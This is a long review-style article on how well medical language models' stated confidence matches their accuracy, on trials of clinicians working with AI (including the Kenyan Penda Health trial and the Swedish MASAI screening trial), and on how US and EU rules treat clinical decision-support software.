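Calibration has improved on ordinary examination questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical examination questions. The expected calibration error was 0.127 for GPT-4o, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Higher accuracy did not always mean better calibration. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, at 90.4%, but a calibration error of 0.094.

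The average error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of this variation is noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions. With that many questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would have an error of about 0.024 on average.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues found a similar improvement on 500 MedMCQA questions. Their results are in the first two rows below. The others come from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, a preliminary study that ran OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol once on each set of questions:

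| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MedMCQA | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 |
| GPT-5 | MedMCQA | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 |
| GPT-6 Sol | MetaMedQA (examination questions, some unanswerable) | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 |
| GPT-6 Sol | PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 |
| GPT-6 Sol | DiagnosisArena (difficult published cases) | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 |

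GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5 were tested on different questions, so the table does not show that GPT-6 Sol is worse calibrated. MetaMedQA includes 162 questions whose correct response is "I don't know or cannot answer", and these account for 148 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors. On the 1,096 ordinary questions it was right 94.6% of the time, so even 100% confidence would have been only about five points too high. It was more overconfident on the difficult cases, and even more so on the unanswerable questions.

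Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, chooses among options that the user sets in advance and returns a probability for each, instead of writing an answer. The company trained it to make those probabilities match observed frequencies. On MetaMedQA its calibration error was 0.063, less than half that of GPT-6 Sol. But if a hospital accepted only the more confident half of the answers, about 94% would be right with either model, because GPT-6 Sol was more accurate overall. On the difficult cases, Jev's answers with a probability of 90% or more were right only 76% of the time.

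### From examination questions to patients

An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it and has one agreed answer, but a patient may have left something out. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a patient reports stomach pain and fever, and a language model diagnoses food poisoning. Even if that diagnosis is correct, high confidence would be unjustified, because the same symptoms fit appendicitis or a urinary infection.

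The evidence in a case may also conflict. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-4.1-nano chose between two diagnoses. In one group of cases with moderate but conflicting evidence, its accuracy was 44% and its average confidence was 73%. The size of this gap means little because the model is very small and the result comes from only nine trials.

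Multiple-choice questions also include the right diagnosis, so the model only has to recognise it. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite results for OpenAI's older o1 model, which solved 62% of the DiagnosisArena cases when given options and 31% when it had to write the diagnosis itself. If a model with those scores reported 62% confidence in both formats, it would be calibrated on the multiple-choice questions but would overstate its accuracy by a factor of two on the ward, where there are no options to choose from.

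Doctors sometimes disagree on the correct diagnosis. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), two psychiatrists independently read 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. When both thought a note contained enough information for a diagnosis, they chose the same exact diagnosis in 80% of cases and the same broad group of disorders in 89.5%. A model's 80% confidence could therefore look perfectly calibrated if researchers require an exact match, but too low if they accept any diagnosis in the same group.

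A model that has learned the usual pattern may also repeat it when a patient's presentation is unusual. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested leading models of the time, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on problems designed to defeat habitual reasoning. The models often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, so sampling made them look surer than they should have been. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, report that irrelevant mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorted both accuracy and confidence.

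### Adjusting for the unusual case

Ordinary recalibration can't correct for unusual patients, because it gives every patient with the same stated confidence the same corrected number, even if the model is right less often for unusual ones. The correction has to use some measure of how unusual the patient is. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Qin and colleagues, who made a model's confidence more reliable by adjusting it for atypical presentations.

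Ren and colleagues built a related method, MedConf. After the model makes a diagnosis, MedConf retrieves medical texts about that disease and lists its expected symptoms. It then marks each symptom as supported or contradicted by what the patient said, or as missing, and the model turns these marks into a confidence score. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis scored 30 out of 100 because decisive symptoms were missing.

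With Llama 3.1 on one set of conversations, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 above the average of the 27 other methods. That average is fairly easy to beat because it includes some very poor methods, but Ren and colleagues report that MedConf also beat the best of the 27. The score has a drawback for unusual patients. A diagnosis of heart attack loses points if the patient has no chest pain, which is fair as a warning, but a wrong diagnosis that looks more typical may then score higher. The doctor can still use the list of symptoms to decide what to ask next.

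### Declining to answer

When the right answer is uncertain, a model's output should state this or request more information. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested this by replacing the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option in only 19% of cases and GPT-4o in 38%. However, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, so its stated confidence still gave some warning of errors when it failed to abstain.

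The test is a little unfair, because the question still contained enough information and only the right option was missing. The results for GPT-6 Sol suggest that this matters. It chose "None of the above" for 74% of the questions where that was the correct answer, but it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 9% of the questions where that was correct. The second group included 100 questions about an organ that does not exist. Nobody had told the model that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier work that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate from 4% to between 44% and 52%.

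Vaguer warnings lower confidence less. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues added notes to the standard questions saying that details might be missing, GPT-5's average confidence fell by about one point at most. They count this as a failure, but the questions themselves and the models' accuracy did not change, and lower confidence would have made GPT-5's calibration worse.

Presacan and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in conditions closer to practice. They revealed each psychiatric note section by section, and at every stage a model could diagnose, request more information or abstain. The models often diagnosed too early, when they were less accurate, and rarely requested more information unless the prompt encouraged it. Even with the whole note and an instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the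 patients they should have left undiagnosed. Stronger caution mainly replaced these errors with abstentions in cases where a diagnosis was possible.

The 60% figure is based on a disputed set of cases. Both psychiatrists judged the information insufficient in 9% of the notes and disagreed about roughly another 10%, which a third psychiatrist decided. Up to half of the "insufficient" cases could therefore be ones that a qualified psychiatrist would have diagnosed.

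A hospital could instead set its own rule for deferral, in which the system passes a case to a human when its confidence falls outside a set range. If GPT-6 Sol had deferred every DiagnosisArena case where its confidence was below 90%, it would have kept 71 of every 100 cases and got about six of them wrong. Doctors would have received the other 29, including about 18 that the model had right. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the doctors' time and on how much harm the six errors would do.

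### Confidence in words

Most doctors who consult a language model will see phrases such as "most likely" or "could be" rather than a number. MYCIN also printed phrases, but each stood for a fixed range of certainty factors. A language model's phrases have no such definitions and may reflect the style the model learned rather than the strength of the evidence.

Researchers can measure how much uncertainty a model expresses by counting the hedges in its answers. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* does this with a fixed set of rules, which makes the score easy to audit. But the count measures only wording, so a model that adds "possibly" to every sentence will score as uncertain whether or not it is right.

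The list of possible diagnoses in an answer also conveys confidence, since a doctor who sees only one disease may assume that others are unlikely. *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) describes a test on 29 invented cases in which several models were good at naming the final diagnosis but weak at listing and keeping track of alternatives.

Further training can make the wording more informative. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise when a hospital note left the diagnosis uncertain. The best model without further training did so in 6% of cases, and models trained on examples did so in 59% to 66%. In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), models labelled each diagnosis with low, medium or high confidence. After standard training, accuracy was about the same for all three labels.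 With a new method that taught the parts of an argument in stages, accuracy rose with each level of confidence and reached 82% for "high". Wrong diagnoses labelled "high" fell from 17.4% of all answers to 3.1%. The test used only 50 cases, each run five times, so it is weak evidence that the labels would be as reliable for other patients.

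## Do clinicians decide better with the machine, and does showing its confidence help?

Even if a program's confidence is perfectly calibrated, it doesn't help patients unless it changes what doctors decide. Researchers test whether a program improves decisions by comparing doctors who have it with doctors who don't. Some experiments also vary what the program shows, such as a probability or an explanation.

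### Doctors with language models

The best-known trial took place in late 2023 with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six difficult cases from the set that Berner and colleagues had used to test QMR and competing programs. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. All the physicians could use their ordinary reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. Without knowing which group an answer came from, graders scored the final diagnosis, the alternatives, the findings for and against each, and the next steps.

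The same group then studied decisions about treatment and further testing, which often have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024; journal version 2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases that required such decisions.

Two trials from 2026 came closer to practice. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical model, and specialists compared the assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken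 consultations with a simulated patient, some of them with an AI assistant that listened and displayed possible diagnoses.

| Trial | Measure | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2023 | Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, 2023–24 | Mean score | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Cardiology | Assessments with significant errors | 24.3% | 13.1% | |
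| Spanish consultations | Right diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | 74.6% | |

In the diagnosis trial, the difference between physicians with and without GPT-4 could easily be chance, but a benefit of up to eight points is also compatible with the data. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not test why the physicians with GPT-4 failed to match it, so they did not necessarily ignore good advice. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote theirs unaided. GPT-4 also received cases that doctors had already examined and summarised, as MYCIN did in its blinded test.

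The gain in the management trial was statistically significant, but the graders gave credit for good answers without deducting points for bad ones. Language models write at length, so physicians who borrowed from GPT-4 may have scored better partly by writing more. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

The Spanish doctors' first diagnosis was right in a larger share of consultations with the assistant, by nine percentage points, but the difference could have been due to chance. The doctors without the assistant were not allowed to look anything up, which makes its benefit look larger than it would be in a real clinic. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

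The cardiology result is harder to dismiss, because the specialists looked for errors as well as omissions. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. The cardiologists could also correct the model using facts it lacked. AMIE had only undated written reports, and it flagged one of two measurements of a patient's heart function as an error. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the two tests.

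Newer models have not closed the gap between assisted doctors and the model alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians with a GPT-5.4 assistant improved modestly but did worse than leading models working alone. Those who used the assistant exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the assistant did, so they must have had good ideas that the assistant lacked.

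### What happened to the patients in Kenya

These trials assessed written answers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of patients' health. An exception is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues that followed patients for two weeks.

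The trial took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. Most of the care there comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a program based on GPT-4o. As an officer filled in the patient's record, the program checked the entries and displayed advice automatically.

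The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or hospital care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the program and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is a reason for caution, but it was needed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the program group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the program, so a small benefit is plausible, but the trial did not establish one.

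A panel of family physicians also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the program, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the panel judged what the officers had written, and the program let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the officers' thinking. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier trials, found that language models improved the quality of documentation, but roughly 26% to 36% of the documentation still contained factual errors.

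Even if the diagnoses were better, few patients benefited, perhaps because only 2% had a treatment failure without the program. Many of the infections seen at these clinics probably clear up whatever the officer prescribes. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate but not a modest drop. Care was also good to begin with. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of the same network, Penda had already made large improvements with rule-based reminders and other quality measures.

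The program did save some money. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, and running the model cost four.

### Beating both the doctor and the machine

A doctor using a program can do better than without it but still worse than the program alone. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. As Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports, clinicians did seven percentage points better with AI than without it, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

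Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the effect sizes. Teams of a person and an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. The team beat the person by 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

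A small example shows why a weaker partner has trouble adding anything. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and a program in 80:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 |

The doctor and the program are both right in 60 cases. They disagree in another 30, of which the program gets 20 right and the doctor ten. If the doctor always knew which answer to trust, the team would be right in 90 cases. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, the team would be right in 75 on average, fewer than the program's 80. To beat the program, she has to choose correctly in more than 20 of the 30 disagreements.

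The two can reach 90 only because they make different mistakes. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that groups of several people and several AI models diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups made up only of people or only of models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to differences between the errors people and models make. A group can combine its members' answers by a fixed rule, but a doctor at work has to decide whether to trust their own answer or the machine's.

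Practice might help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro's results, argues that most experiments gave people too little chance to learn. The criticism is fair, but people don't always learn from practice. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the physicians who saw 60 outcomes still believed the program's worthless labels.

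### Radiologists who saw the probability

If a program shows its confidence, a doctor should be able to follow it when its confidence is high and rely on her own judgment when it is low. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested this by having professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of each possible abnormality. For some patients the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, for some the clinical history, and for others both or neither. The AI had only the X-ray.

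*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk on the results by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers. The AI ranked patients better than 78% of the 227 radiologists did. It beat 90% of them on a measure that, like the Brier score, also penalises wrong probabilities. Yet seeing its probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did better when they were unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and worse when its confidence was low. Seeing the clinical history did improve their diagnoses.

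Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. The radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both came largely from the same image. The same double counting made the early Bayesian programs overconfident.

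Weighing the two correctly is hard even for someone who knows the mathematics. Suppose 5% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist thinks the probability for this patient is 60%, and the AI gives 30%. If both are well calibrated, the right answer depends on what each of them has seen:

| What the two opinions are based on | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| The AI used everything the radiologist noticed, and more | 30% |
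| The radiologist used everything the AI did, and more | 60% |
| Each used separate, independent evidence | 92% |

The last figure comes from Bayes' rule. If the AI gives a probability of 30% for something that only 5% of patients have, its evidence has raised the odds about eightfold. Multiplying the radiologist's odds of 1.5 (a probability of 60%) by eight gives odds of about 12, or a probability of 92%. But 30% looks like a reason for doubt. A radiologist who averaged the two probabilities would end up at 45%, which is wrong in all of these situations. Such errors may explain why the AI's less certain predictions did harm.

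A doctor who sees a calibrated probability can therefore do better than the program alone only if she has information the program lacks, such as the patient's history, and adds it without counting the evidence from the image twice. If she has no further information, she should accept the program's probability.

### Colours, curves and fixed weights

Hospitals could display confidence as something other than a percentage, but few of the recent studies isolate the effect of the display. The Kenyan program showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in 28.4%.

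A red light shows how serious a problem is supposed to be, but not how often red alerts are right. An officer who had known that figure might have taken the alerts more seriously, but the trial did not test this.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a program built after clinicians had rejected plain risk scores because they came without an explanation. AICare draws a curve of the patient's risk over time and lists the test results that contributed most to it. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians judged cases with and without the program. With it, they were significantly more confident in their diagnoses but about as accurate as without it. This made their calibration worse, unless they had been underconfident to begin with. Senior clinicians checked the underlying data more than junior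 ones did, although 16 people are too few to say much about either group.

Another approach is to use a formula to combine the doctor's confidence with the AI's probability. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, doctors looked for fetuses that lacked the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and stated how sure they were from 0 to 100%. Senior doctors' confidence counted for half of the final score and junior doctors' for 30%.

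The combined score for senior doctors was right in 98.1% of cases, compared with 96.8% for the doctors alone and about 97% for the AI alone. With 100 test cases, the difference is about one case. Half of the fetuses tested had the abnormality, which is rare in ordinary pregnancies, so a clinic could not use the same weights and cut-off without adjusting them. But the method protects patients from a doctor who is inconsistent in how much weight they give the AI.

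### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

Doctors might be able to tell from a program's reasons when it is wrong, even if they can't tell from a number. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study of 457 American hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia too often in very old patients. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

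| Help | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which gave attentive readers a clue that something was wrong. Even so, showing the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, and that gain could be due to chance. A heat map shows which parts of an image affected the model's output, but the clinician has to guess how.

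Language models can give their reasons in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with scans. One group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms:

| What the radiologist saw | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
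|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support that very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw none. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 solved one more of the 20 cases, or five percentage points, when asked to reason in steps. The reasoning gave no significant advantage among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but it did in another analysis that adjusted statistically for whether the model was right.

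More surprisingly, the radiologists shown the ranked list were the most likely to repeat the model's first choice when it was wrong, even though the list shows uncertainty and doctors are used to thinking in such lists. In three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. These percentages do not measure persuasion alone, because the formats produced errors in different cases and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided.

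### Using confidence to divide the work

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiment that, unless radiologists learn to weigh the AI's probability correctly, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. The hospital would use confidence to decide who handles each case, so radiologists would rarely have to combine the AI's opinion with their own.

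CoDoC, which researchers at Google and their colleagues published in 2023, is a method for making that division. It needs past cases with three pieces of information: the AI's confidence score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each range of scores, it works out whether the AI or the doctor was more reliable. With invented numbers, the result might be

| AI score for cancer | AI right | Doctor right | Who decides |
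|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 99% | 97% | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 65% | 85% | Doctor |
| Above 0.7 | 93% | 88% | AI |

The scores need not be calibrated probabilities, because the method learns from the records how reliable the AI is at each score. But those records must match the hospital's current patients, so a deferral rule can fail in a new hospital for the same reasons as a risk model. CoDoC was tested on past mammograms from British breast screening, where two readers normally examine each image, and the results did not affect any patient's care. It would have cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the readers' work by two thirds.

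MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, divided the work in real screening and more cautiously. An AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. The researchers published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, after following the women for two years:

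| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed clear. They matter because a program could raise the detection rate by finding harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. That drop could be chance, but the trial did show that the rate was not appreciably higher with AI, even with 44% fewer readings.

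Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without AI. Some of these women may live longer because of early diagnosis, and others may have been treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Later screening rounds may show how many women are in each category.

These results are much better than those of the older detection software that American radiologists used, but the division of work may not fully explain the difference. The program was more accurate and also marked suspicious areas on high-risk images for the radiologists. The trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the second reader.

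Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that if machines take the routine cases, doctors are left with only the hardest ones and lose the skills they need for them. They argue this without measuring it, and the Polish colonoscopy study supports it only weakly. The objection applies less to MASAI, where a radiologist still read every image, than to CoDoC, where the AI would decide some cases alone. A more immediate danger of deferring fully to the AI is that no doctor sees its confident mistakes.

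### Who should go first?

When a doctor and a program work on the same case, the hospital has to choose whose opinion comes first. A doctor who decides before seeing the program's answer forms an independent opinion, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the doctor and program are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). If the doctor sees the program's answer first and goes along with it, they always agree and are right 80% of the time. In practice, doctors and programs make some of the same errors, so the advantage is smaller.

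Clinicians gave their diagnoses first in all seven clinical studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). In one, 21 specialists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel.

On the other hand, doctors may defend a diagnosis they have already made, though the evidence for this from the online trial of early and late lists for general practitioners was inconclusive. In a related finding from Liu and colleagues' 52 studies, reported in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

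*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial that compared two orders of working, with either the clinician or GPT-4 giving the first opinion. The aim was to find out why GPT-4 had helped so little in the first trial by Goh and colleagues. This time the model had instructions for working with a clinician. It produced its own analysis, then listed the points of agreement and disagreement with the clinician's. The 70 clinicians scored about 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the model did. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

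In that trial, doctors got most of the benefit whether they gave their own view before or after seeing the program's advice. A hospital that asks for the doctor's view first might lose a few points of accuracy, or none, but it gets a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the advice. Without that record, it can't tell which of the doctor's later mistakes came from the program.

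## What do regulators and courts require of the advice and of the doctor?

American and European regulators both rely on clinicians to catch a program's mistakes. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can check its advice. A doctor who misses a mistake may have to defend that failure in court.

### The American exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets all of these conditions:

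1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

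Under the first condition, programs that mark mammograms or analyze heart tracings are always devices. Drug interaction warnings are usually exempt. Some data could be classified either way. The FDA counts a single blood glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a signal.

The fourth condition is the hardest to judge. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software show the doctor whether any of the patient's data are missing. One of FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and supply a summary of its performance.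 FDA would still regulate it, because the doctor can't tell which information it used, how the cases were spread across the sites, or what most influenced the recommendation.

### What FDA changed in 2026

The new guidance replaced FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), which had treated far more software as devices. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

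| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Device | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Device | Same leniency for some scores, such as long-term heart risk, but not for risk in the next 24 hours |
| Time-critical advice | Fails conditions 3 and 4 | Fails condition 4 |
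| When automation bias is more likely | With a single answer, or under time pressure | Under time pressure |
| A sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

In 2022, FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept a single answer than one from a list, citing only a 2004 aerospace conference paper. The claim is doubtful in medicine, because radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when they saw a ranked list. FDA was right to drop the claim, but this does not mean that single recommendations are safe.

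FDA's example of its leniency for single diagnoses is a program that works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and names one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". FDA does not define that phrase with a number or explain how a developer should establish that it applies. A language model's own confidence would be a poor guide, since even recent models can be overconfident.

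FDA's treatment of risk scores also leaves calibration unchecked. FDA would probably now exempt models like QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which estimate long-term risk from routine data, although only QRISK2 was well calibrated. The exemption depends on the kind of data and the urgency of the decision, so a model can qualify even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

Under FDA's guidance, alarms for life-threatening conditions remain medical devices, and the Epic sepsis model appears to be such an alarm. But the guidance is not binding and only sets out how FDA intends to apply the law.

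### A label for predictive tools, and its removal

A second US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required disclosure instead of approval. ONC certifies electronic record software, and hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid reductions in their Medicare payments.

The HTI-1 rule, which ONC (2024) published in January of that year, required developers of certified software to disclose facts about the predictive tools they supplied with it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required items on how each tool was built, validated and maintained. When ONC finalised the rule, Healthcare Dive reported that users also had to be able to find out about known risks and inappropriate uses.

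On validity, ONC required developers to describe how well a tool performed in test data, any testing on data from elsewhere, and how they would monitor it over time. It set no minimum score and did not single out calibration, but a hospital considering a sepsis model could have learned from these descriptions whether anyone had tested it outside the places where it was built.

The requirement took effect at the end of 2024, and a year later ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would abolish it. The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) defended the disclosures in a letter comparing them to a nutrition label. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep them, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed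 rule* reports.

ONC had a point if it meant doctors at the bedside, who probably read such documents as rarely as the doctors in McDonald's experiment read the articles supporting his reminders. But hospitals need the information to choose a tool and set the alert threshold, and their association wanted it.

ONC published the final rule in October 2026. It removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 proposed. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule still removes every required disclosure about decision support tools, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive ones. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027.

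National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out that developers may still have duties under FDA rules, laws against discrimination and their contracts with customers. A hospital that wants test results can therefore demand them in its contract, although a small hospital may have little power to insist. In its fourth condition for exemption, FDA also encourages developers to describe their testing, but it does not review exempt software before sale, so developers largely judge for themselves whether they have disclosed enough.

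### Human oversight in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI program as high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. This covers most AI software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the Act has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk programs so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a program must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

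These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to medical devices.

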